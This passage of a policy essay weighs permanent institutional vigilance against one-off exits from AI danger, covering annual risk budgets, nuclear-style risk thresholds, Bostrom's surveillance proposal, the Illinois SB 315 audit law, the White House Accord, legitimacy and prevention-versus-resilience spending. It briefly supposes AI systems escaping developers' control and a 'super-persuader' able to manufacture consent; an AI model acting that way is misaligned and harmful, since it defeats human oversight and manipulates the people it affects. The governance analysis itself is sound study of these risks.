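Bensinger compares a pivotal act to putting out a fire, since nobody would hold a vote while the building burned down. The comparison does support acting in some cases. If an AI were already out of control and no institution could respond in time, someone who could shut it down should do so without waiting for wide consent. Critch also wants humanity to have that ability in an emergency, so long as AI developers are not the ones planning to use it. But a fire brigade gets its authority before the fire starts, under rules the public can change, and it leaves once the fire is out. A developer that had to keep all its rivals shut down could never stop enforcing the shutdown.

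## What must institutions do if the danger never ends?

Casper, who describes AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge, doubts that any single group will be able to shut down all its rivals. He argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He expects it to spread, because earlier transformative technologies did and because power is too deeply embedded in global structures for one group to seize it. For example, no country used the nuclear weapons of the 1940s to take control of the world.

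Once powerful AI has spread, some of the people who control it will be reckless or malicious. Solving alignment wouldn't change that, since an aligned system does what its operators want. Casper thinks alignment would be enough only if operators were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe could arise from complex effects across society. He points out that nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, and remain dangerous because of institutions. So he wants people working on AI safety to focus on government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparation. He thinks progress on alignment can even do harm, by speeding up AI development and making misuse more damaging.

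The nuclear example supports his case for permanent work better than it supports his expectation that AI will spread widely. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after 81 years, partly because governments inspect facilities and guard materials. Institutions might likewise slow the spread of dangerous AI as well as deal with its consequences.

### Is technical alignment still necessary?

In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes says that hardly any alignment researchers think solving alignment would be sufficient. But he considers it necessary, because without it more and more people would have a profitable recipe for making powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. To avoid extinction, he argues, people must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure developers follow them. He compares this to research on dangerous viruses,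 where it was worth inventing better precautions even though some laboratories still work with inadequate ones.

Casper answers that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already, and that AI companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. If there is an 80% chance that the methods are adequate and, independently, a 50% chance that every important developer uses them, the chance of both is 40%. Perfecting the methods would raise it to 50%, while getting every important developer to use them would raise it to 80%. If the two starting figures were swapped, improving the methods would help more.

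Casper bases his optimism on the fact that people following the best safety practices of their time have rarely triggered disasters. This is weak evidence about AI, because we may not yet know any adequate safety practices for it. Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align than present systems. If he is right, even good institutions would have no adequate practices to enforce except a ban.

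### A challenge of "a few decades at most"

Another commenter on Casper's essay expects the institutional challenge to end. The commenter argues that systems far more competent than people would transform global coordination, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. The commenter also expects humanity to hand control to a successor within a few decades, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence, which would make today's institutional difficulties obsolete. Casper suspects that this view depends on a small group taking over the world. The commenter denies this and compares the change to the way governments had to adapt to the internet and widespread democracy.

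The commenter's argument is a good reason to expect the work of present-day people to end, but a weaker reason to expect the danger to end. The successors might also be able to build AI that could destroy them, and would then need to guard against it. Greater intelligence could help them make and verify agreements, but it could also help them cheat. Even if the commenter is right, people still need institutions that work until the handover.

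### Annual risk budgets

For a chance S of surviving T years, the average hazard must be no more than −ln(S)/T a year. The table gives this limit for several periods.

| Period | Hazard for a 90% chance of survival | Hazard for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
| 1,000 years | 0.01% a year | 0.001% a year |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% a year | 0.0001% a year |

If AI would pose a 2% annual risk to humanity's survival without any oversight, institutions would have to remove about 95% of that risk to give humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century. For the same chance of surviving a thousand years, they would have to remove 99.5%. They also couldn't easily make up for a bad period. Ten years at 1% would use up 95% of the risk allowed for the century, leaving about 0.006% a year for the other ninety.

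All developers have to share this budget. The law firm briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If 200 models equally shared a budget of 0.1% a year, each could have a risk of only about one in 200,000 a year.

A few decades without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the institutions were meeting such a target, as with the nuclear record since 1945. Regulators would need evidence from smaller failures and near misses, and a method for estimating the risk in advance.

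### How nuclear regulators limit annual risk

Nuclear regulators already work with numbers this small. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The limit for a large release of radioactivity is one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one.

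Engineers estimate these risks by tracing possible accidents back to their causes and forward to their consequences. If the estimated risk is too high, the operator adds safety measures and repeats the estimate. The operator needs a licence, which the regulator can withdraw. It must also update its safety analysis regularly, and inspectors check the plant throughout its life.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the two thresholds Britain uses for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This rule suits a permanent danger because it becomes stricter as safety measures become cheaper.

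A 90% chance of surviving a century is a lax target by nuclear standards. It allows an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year, which for each person is ten times the annual risk of death that Britain considers unacceptable from a nuclear plant. Holding the extinction risk from AI to one in a million a year would give humanity a 99.99% chance of surviving a century.

AI would also need a limit on the total risk from all developers. If 100 reactors each had a one-in-10,000 annual risk of core damage, the chance of damage at one or more of them would be about 1% a year. Society can survive a damaged reactor, but not human extinction caused by a single AI system. A regulator would therefore have to reduce the risk it allows each developer as the number of developers grew.

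### Why AI has no comparable limit

The main obstacle is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and her co-authors point to the lack of past incidents, poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the division of knowledge between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers.

Uncertainty can make a risk unacceptable even when the central estimate looks safe. Suppose the annual risk from a system is equally likely to be 0.0001%, 0.01% or 1%. The middle figure is a tenth of the century's annual risk budget of 0.1%, but the average is 0.34%, more than three times the budget. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% case.

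A numerical limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and companies might disagree about what to measure. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts only the risk its system adds to a world that already contains its competitors' systems, every company could excuse its own recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

They therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of catastrophic risk, but a system that passes them could still pose an unacceptable risk.

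Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found many of the same problems. Researchers had begun to break cyberattacks into steps and estimate how much AI helped with each, but loss of control was still hard to quantify because of the lack of past cases. Companies applied capability thresholds inconsistently and often left out the safety margins that the European Union's code of practice requires to allow for errors in testing and failures of safeguards.

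### Watching everyone

One way to manage a permanent danger would be to give governments the power to stop almost anyone from causing a catastrophe. Bostrom (2019) considers this in his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger policing and governance.

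States would need an extremely reliable way to stop individuals and small groups from carrying out highly illegal acts. The world would also need a way to stop states themselves from using dangerous technologies or refusing to control them. Bostrom mentions AI as one technology that might give an advantage to the state that struck first.

Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems look for suspicious behaviour and alert officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

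The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that means more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, and any success would destroy civilisation, civilisation would have a 90% chance of surviving only if the police had no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing any given attempt.

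Bostrom argues that governments might need to build such a system in advance, because they could have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. He admits that even an unused system would make tyranny easier. Requiring several independent bodies to approve its use might help, but he leaves open how well this would work. A world government might also seem less legitimate than national ones, and if people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never allow an alternative. If permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, a 0.1% annual chance of irreversible capture would use up the whole risk budget for a century.

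Bostrom doesn't judge whether the protection would be worth these dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Dividing oversight among many institutions

Casper's priorities suggest a more dispersed system, in which auditors, regulators and developers check different parts of the work, and employees and outsiders can report problems. No single body would need power over everyone, and one could notice what another had missed. If three independent checks each caught 90% of dangerous failures, only 0.1% would get past all three. But if 5% of failures were invisible to every check, at least fifty times as many would get through. Adding auditors therefore helps much less if they all use the same tests.

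The better design depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. As long as the most dangerous AI needs huge data centres, regulators can watch a limited number of developers instead of eight billion people. If people could build equally dangerous systems at home, company audits would miss most of them. The world would then need either strong defences or policing closer to what Bostrom describes.

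Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures in the most dangerous fields, such as tracking biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, but warns that these might protect us only temporarily. Dispersed oversight of AI could likewise be right for now but inadequate later.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 and borrows much from laws in California and New York. The audit requirement applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the company and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

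The next table lists the main recurring duties, drawn from LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*; the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026); and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Update the company's published safety framework | Every year |
| Publish a transparency report | Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
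| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Regularly |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Hire an independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |

The state must also produce annual reports, and large developers help pay the system's running costs, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Steady funding could help oversight continue after public attention moves elsewhere. Mandatory incident reporting should also give regulators better data than the voluntary databases that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

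The audit is much weaker than nuclear regulation. The auditor checks whether the company is substantially complying with the law and examines its internal controls. But the company writes the safety framework itself, so it could follow a poor one faithfully and still leave a high risk. The audit has no equivalent of an annual limit on the chance of catastrophe, and the law provides for fines, not for a licence that the state could withdraw. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Even for a company with revenue of $500 million, the larger fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

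Auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts, but the developer still hires them. Ziosi and her co-authors note that in many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor and decided what the audit would examine. They mention proposals to pool funding and to have regulators assign auditors in rotation. Illinois does require companies to publish a summary and a redacted report, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

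The law may also become outdated. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^23 in ten years, far below the threshold. A small company could then build a dangerous system while earning too little revenue to need an audit. If a problem appeared at a random point in the year, the next annual audit would be six months away on average. Regulators managing a permanent danger would need to revise their thresholds repeatedly and act between audits.

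### The cost if there was an exit

If the danger could have ended, managing it forever might be a serious mistake. Suppose someone could end it by taking a one-off 5% risk of extinction, while permanent management would keep the risk at 0.1% a year. Permanent management would be safer for about the first 51 years. Over a century, it would give humanity a 90% chance of survival instead of 95%, and over a thousand years, 37% instead of 95%. If institutions held the risk at 0.01% a year, ending the danger would become the safer choice only after about 500 years. People would also have to pay for the oversight and would lose the benefits of systems that regulators blocked.

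But good institutions can also keep the danger low until a safer exit is available, and in Binder's model a lower background hazard justifies a longer wait. The larger loss would come if permanent management stopped people from finding or using an exit. Taking money and researchers away from alignment could do this, because many of the exits people hope for depend on aligned AI. Letting powerful AI spread could also do this, because a later settlement would need more people to agree. Regulators and auditors might also be slow to accept that the danger had ended, because they would lose their jobs.

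Even a well-designed annual limit on risk could prevent the danger from ending. A regulator that allowed no more than 0.1% risk in any year would refuse a deployment that carried a 1% risk but would end the danger for good. Ten years of permitted risk would also add up to about 1%, and the danger would still be there. The regulator could make an exception for systems that would permanently reduce the danger, but it would need strong evidence that they would do so, because every developer that wanted to exceed the limit would have a reason to claim that its system qualified.

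## Do arrangements meant to last for generations need to be legitimate?

Audits and risk limits protect people only while companies and governments comply with them. If the danger never ends, most of the people who must comply will have had no part in making the rules. People who think vigilance will always be needed therefore tend to care whether an arrangement is legitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. The public might trust a dishonest inspectorate for decades, or reject an honest one because of a rumour. An arrangement's survival depends mainly on sociological legitimacy, but imposing it on eight billion people is justified only if it is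 legitimate in the normative sense.

### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic authority. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third source, throughput, which is the quality of the process between participation and results, including its accountability, transparency and openness to the people affected. Schmidt argues that when the process is oppressive or corrupt, people also doubt the participation and the results.

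An institution that prevents rare catastrophes will find it hard to earn legitimacy from its results alone. A few decades without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that its inspectors achieved anything, while its costs are visible every year. Publishing near misses would help, but only if people trusted the inspectors to report them honestly, so this kind of legitimacy based on results ("output legitimacy") depends on good procedure.

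Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, nevertheless argues that international law can have some legitimacy because of what it achieves, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. If he is right, a body that prevented extinction would have some right to rule, however it began. But its founders would have to show that it worked, and they would be asking for obedience before they could.

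Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* proposes a standard of legitimacy that requires more than the consent of states but doesn't require global institutions to be as democratic as states. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and must broadly keep to its own rules and purposes. Outsiders must have enough information to judge whether it does these things, and must be able to challenge its aims.

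A treaty that governments signed once and could never revisit would fail this test, because the test requires continuing consent. The test is also hard to apply to AI, since many of the strongest developers are in China, which is not a democracy. Keohane later adapted it to places without strong governments or genuinely democratic publics, though his examples were areas with weak states rather than rival great powers.

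Standards of legitimacy can change. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that they depend on the communities that must accept an institution's authority and on the wider norms of the time. An AI inspectorate founded in 2030 would have to satisfy people in 2130, who may have very different ideas about fair government and may abandon the inspectorate if they can't amend it.

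### How acceptance makes rules cheaper to keep

People who accept a rule need less policing. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule and would pay a penalty F if inspectors caught it. Suppose also that its managers would give up an amount L to avoid breaking a rule they consider legitimate. They will comply if the chance of getting caught is at least

(G − L)/F.

If G is $10 million, F is $50 million and L is zero, inspectors must catch 20% of violators. If L is $8 million, they need to catch only 4%. With 1,000 facilities and inspections that always find a violation, that means 40 inspections a year instead of 200. Over a century, acceptance would save 16,000 inspections.

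A government that relies on coercion also needs its successors to keep up the coercion. If a country has an election every four years and each new government has a 5% chance of dismantling the arrangement, it has a 28% chance of lasting a century. If wide acceptance reduces the risk at each election to 1%, the chance of lasting a century rises to 78%. An international arrangement is more fragile. If it needed five countries, each with the same 1% risk at each election, it would have only a 28% chance of lasting that long.

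The size of L for international rules has to be measured, not derived from theories of rightful authority, and measuring it is difficult. Governments usually join treaties they were already willing to obey, and those that comply have a reason to call the rules fair afterwards. Comparing governments that approve of a rule with governments that don't would therefore exaggerate the effect of approval. A better study would vary how a rule was made while keeping its content and penalties the same. Researchers can do this with volunteers in a laboratory but hardly with states, and we can learn little from small laboratory stakes about how a government that fears military defeat would act.

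The $8 million above is therefore only an illustration. If L were $1 million, inspectors would still need to catch 18% of violators, and acceptance would save very little.

The evidence from individual treaties is mixed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. Many members have long complained that the nuclear powers kept their weapons while asking everyone else to go without. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and later tested a bomb, but most members stayed. An arrangement can evidently last for more than half a century despite a serious complaint about its fairness, at least if most countries benefit from it.

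Arrangements held together by coercion can also last a long time, as the Soviet Union did for 69 years. It depended on large numbers of police, soldiers and informers, who could stop cooperating. AI could remove that weakness. Bostrom put the cost of watching everyone on Earth at less than 1% of world output. If machines did the watching and enforcing, a government could maintain an unpopular arrangement cheaply and with few people's help. The practical argument for legitimacy is therefore weakest where abuse would be hardest to stop, which is a reason not to defend legitimacy only on the grounds that it is useful.

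### Emergency powers without an end date

Someone who expects the danger to end soon can defend an arrangement that few people agreed to by arguing, as governments do for emergency powers, that the danger is exceptional, that ordinary lawmaking is too slow, and that the powers will end when the danger does. To keep such powers temporary, the Roman Republic normally limited a dictator's term to six months, but Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

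If the danger never ends, powers that last as long as it does are permanent. The claim that lawmaking is too slow also becomes false. A legislature might need two years to pass a law on AI, but a government that is still bypassing the legislature after twenty years can't blame a lack of time.

The risk that emergency powers will be abused also grows the longer they last, as it would for anyone enforcing the result of a pivotal act. The powers continue to provide protection each year too, so keeping them for fifty years could still be worth the risk. But someone who accepted that risk for two years hasn't necessarily accepted it for fifty.

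Expiry dates help only if renewal is difficult. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. The National Assembly must vote for every extension of a state of emergency, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of its members, so supporters have to persuade more people as the emergency goes on.

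A permanent danger could still produce sudden crises, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Officials might then need to shut down data centres within hours. But if legislators know that such crises will recur, they can decide in advance who may order a shutdown, for how long, and which court will review the order. Governments would therefore have no excuse for inventing their powers during a crisis.

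### Who decides what humanity needs?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that the language of survival could give too much power to whoever defines the threat. They are responding to a policy framework by Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat dangers to humanity as security problems, much as they already treat dangers to the nation. Sears called this "existential security", a term Ord uses instead for a condition of low risk.

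Sears drew on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders win acceptance for exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. Hobson and Corry point out that a threat is usually direct and close, while a risk may be distant and uncertain. Governments that used exceptional measures against mere risks would always have reasons to use them. Hobson and Corry see the policing that Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world as the most dramatic example so far.

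They also object to treating humanity as a single thing to be protected, because people differ in how much risk they face and how much they cause, and someone has to decide what protecting all of them requires. They fear that the decision will fall to a small security elite working within existing international hierarchies, whose policies will serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

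Two countries that controlled most of the world's advanced chips could ban everyone else from building powerful AI systems, keep building their own, and describe the result as security for humanity. One test of their sincerity would be whether they would accept the same inspections and limits themselves.

Hobson and Corry's critique is a reason to worry about who holds power, but it doesn't show that the danger is small or that doing nothing would be fairer. Without collective rules, a few governments and companies would still decide how much risk everyone else faces. Hobson and Corry leave open whether Sears's approach would bring necessary collective action or do more to damage ordinary politics, and they don't estimate how often security measures end in the abuse they describe. Their argument is strongest against an arrangement with no end date, no outside check and no way for weaker countries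 to object.

### When there is no time for consent

Legitimacy takes time to build, and a short acute risk period may not leave enough. Suppose a government could impose an arrangement today or spend a year winning agreement to it. If the risk to humanity's survival in the meantime is 1% a month, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving the year. Waiting then improves humanity's prospects if it makes the arrangement at least 13% more likely to last, for instance by raising the chance that it lasts from 60% to 68%.

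If the hazard is nearly 8% a month, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of surviving the year is only about 40%, so the agreed arrangement would have to be two and a half times as likely to last as the imposed one. If the imposed one had a better than 40% chance of lasting, no amount of extra legitimacy could make up for the delay.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) recognise this problem in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They list qualities that matter more than usual when superintelligence is approaching. One is the ability to make decisions quickly and carry them out worldwide, such as by changing constitutions quickly or imposing global arrangements much faster than countries negotiate treaties. Another, which they call conditional stabilization, is the ability to take drastic measures in time if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic. This might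 mean worldwide surveillance or a single authority above all governments.

Legitimacy is not on their list, which they don't claim is complete, but they describe it as widely valued and say that AI could undermine it. They also give an alternative to speed, which is to slow AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. A lead, a pause or a limit on computing power would therefore give researchers time for safety work and other people time to object.

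Governments can also act first and seek consent soon afterwards, provided the first step is reversible. For example, an emergency limit on training runs could expire after a year unless legislatures approved it. Their approval would give the limit a much better claim to continue, but the world would lose the protection if they refused.

### The White House Accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence reached it quickly and with little public participation. President Trump signed it in September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Before the accord's release, Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, had already noted questions about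 enforcement.

The companies promised four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as technical controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The Accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single testing method. The companies are to work out standards together in regular meetings.

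The White House adopted a charter for its AI task force in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). In December, the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company was to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

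The Illinois law on AI audits is a useful comparison, because it covers similar ground by ordinary legislation.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | The president and six companies | The state legislature |
| When outside auditing starts | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 | Annual audits from 2028 |
| Who hires the auditor | The company | The company |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The public, through a summary and a redacted report |
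| Penalty for non-compliance | None in law | Fines of up to $3 million |

The Accord is much faster than the Illinois law. Its deadline for hiring auditors came about three months after signing, whereas the Illinois audits begin about seventeen months after the law passed. Anyone who thinks the next two years are the most dangerous has good reason to value that speed.

It has little input legitimacy, though, because neither Congress nor the public voted on it. Its procedure is better than having no outside check, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. It is too early to judge the results, and if it prevents a catastrophe, the public may never know.

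The administration had also been secretive about a separate scheme for voluntary government reviews of new models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the scheme's framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed full access to the framework to write good law, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. If only officials and invited companies have read a framework, nobody else can check whether it works well.

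The Accord would be a weak basis for permanent vigilance. If each of the six companies had a 5% annual chance of leaving, the chance that all six were still taking part after ten years would be only about 5%. A new president will take office in January 2029 and need not continue it. The signatories did promise to carry out the measures whether or not they become mandatory, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and the text mentions that the measures could later become law. Congress could therefore keep what works and replace the rest. That would make the Accord a reasonable stopgap, as long as Congress doesn't use it as an excuse to do nothing.

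### Founding acts that won acceptance later

Some institutions have lasted even though their founders broke the rules. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were supposed to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could be changed only if every state agreed. Instead, they wrote a new constitution and declared that nine states could bring it into force. American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's 1947 constitution, and Japan kept it for decades without amending it. Perhaps a developer or government that ended the danger from AI without permission could also win acceptance afterwards.

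These examples are encouraging mostly because they include only arrangements that lasted. The victors of the First World War imposed a settlement on Germany in 1919, and resentment of it helped bring Hitler to power. Someone planning to act first and win acceptance later would need to know how often this works, which a list of famous successes can't show.

The successful cases also left people a good deal of control. Americans held ratifying conventions and soon added a bill of rights, and the Japanese could elect governments and had a procedure for amending their constitution. Later acceptance is evidence of legitimacy when people could have refused. If a superintelligence enforced a settlement that nobody could change, a quiet population might have accepted it or might have given up.

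AI could make people's acceptance of an arrangement even weaker evidence that it is rightful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that can convince almost any person or group of almost anything. Whoever controlled one could give an arrangement complete sociological legitimacy without making it any more rightful. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person giving it had a capable AI adviser of their own. A developer that used a superintelligence to end the danger could probably also use it to persuade everyone that it had been right to do so.

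### Consent to a permanent exit

Permanent vigilance needs legitimacy partly because it has to last, but a one-time exit from the danger may need more consent at the moment of decision. A mistake that can't be reversed can do much more lasting damage than one that can. Suppose an arrangement has a 10% chance of being seriously unjust. If voters would notice and repeal it after eight years, the expected duration of the injustice is 0.8 years. If nobody could ever repeal it and humanity lasted another million years, the expected duration would be 100,000 years.

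Constitutions require broader consent for more consequential decisions, for instance by making amendments harder to pass than ordinary laws. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* applies the same reasoning to AI inside the American government. The Senate confirms senior officials but doesn't have time to approve every employee, which is tolerable because one employee can do only limited harm. An AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so the article suggests that Congress may need a larger say over such systems. The case for requiring broad consent is much stronger for an AI that would settle humanity's future.

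Seeking wide consent can cause delay, and the harm from delay may be irreversible too. Suppose a small group has a 90% chance of ending the danger in time, but a 30% chance of creating a permanent tyranny if it succeeds. Its overall chance of a good outcome is 63%. A broad coalition with only a 70% chance of ending the danger in time, but a 5% chance of creating a tyranny if it succeeds, would do slightly better, at 66.5%. If seeking consent reduced that 70% to 60%, the small group would do better. In these calculations tyranny is as bad as extinction, as it is under Ord's definition. Someone who thought extinction worse would be more willing to let the small group act.

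People who would bear the risk could also have a claim on the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues want everyone alive at the transition to receive a share of what superintelligence makes possible, as compensation for the danger. This would make an exit fairer and probably more popular. But compensating people for a risk isn't the same as asking them before exposing them to it, and anyone who died in a failed attempt would receive nothing.

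Future generations can't consent to a permanent arrangement made before they are born. Its founders could fix only what safety requires, such as a ban on one dangerous kind of system, and leave people free to change everything else. But even that ban might prove to be a mistake. Anyone who believes that every generation must be able to undo the arrangements it inherits has to accept some permanent vigilance, because undoing them could bring the danger back.

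## How should money be split between prevention and resilience?

People who think vigilance will always be needed tend to want some money set aside for surviving a failure of prevention, because an arrangement that people can undo may one day fail. How much depends partly on how long each kind of protection lasts and which disasters it works against.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a threat must get through before it kills everyone. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, for instance because some survivors have stored food and can rebuild. Most writers on AI use "resilience" more broadly, to mean the capacity to contain and recover from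 any harm that prevention fails to stop, which includes response.

The chance of extinction from a given threat is then

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Lowering c by five percentage points reduces this to 0.75%, but lowering e by five points halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a budget could halve each probability, instead of how many points it could remove.

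They conclude that a large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheapest measures in any one layer run out. Suppose each doubling of prevention spending cuts c by 20%, while each doubling of resilience spending cuts e by 10%. Then c is proportional to prevention spending raised to the power −0.32, and e to resilience spending raised to the power −0.15. The best split follows the ratio of those exponents, so prevention gets about 68% of the money and resilience still gets about 32%.

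It may be right to spend all of a small budget on the best layer, because the money may run out before that layer's cheapest measures do. Some layers also can't stop some threats, however much is spent on them. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food rather than on stopping the damage from spreading.

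Economists make a similar distinction. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) separates self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. For example, a lock on a laboratory door is self-protection, and a store of vaccines is self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to national security.

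Self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, can't make extinction smaller. It helps only by stopping a lesser disaster from becoming extinction. Market insurance, which compensates people for a loss, would be useless because nobody would be left to compensate.

### How long protection takes to pay off

Suppose the same budget could either fix a flaw in a system before its launch, removing one percentage point of risk once, or build protection such as better ventilation in public buildings, removing 0.05 points every year. If the danger ends in five years, the protection will have removed only 0.25 points, a quarter as much as the fix. The two are equal after 20 years, and after a century the protection will have removed five points.

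Upkeep makes the protection take longer to break even. If maintaining it costs 1% of the original budget every year, spending that money on more one-off fixes instead would remove 0.01 points a year, assuming their price stays the same. The protection's net benefit is then 0.04 points a year, so it breaks even after 25 years.

Protection can also become obsolete as threats change. If it loses 2% of its remaining effect each year, the total risk it removes in T years is

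0.05 × (1 − 0.98^T)/0.02,

which reaches one point after about 25 years. With both upkeep and obsolescence, breaking even takes about 41 years.

| Effect lost each year | Years to break even, no upkeep | Years to break even, upkeep of 1% of the budget a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
| 1% | 22 | 30 |
| 2% | 25 | 41 |
| 4% | 39 | Never |
| 5% | Never | Never |

Even in the 41-year case, the net benefit of the protection peaks at only about 1.2 points, after 80 years. From then on, maintaining the protection costs more than it is worth.

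The example compares a one-off measure with a lasting one, which isn't quite the same as comparing prevention with resilience. A safer training method that every developer adopted could prevent accidents for decades, whereas stockpiled masks expire. Expecting to need permanent vigilance is a reason to buy lasting protection, whether prevention or resilience, and to favour resilience only where it lasts longer.

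### Adapting to AI that has already spread

Governments and companies can limit which AI systems exist and who may use them, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this becomes harder as training costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from others.

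Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend more work on adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, police can deter them by tracking down and prosecuting attackers (avoidance), and utilities can use AI to find and patch flaws so that the attack fails (defence). If the attack succeeds, hospitals can run on backup power while engineers restart the grid (remedy).

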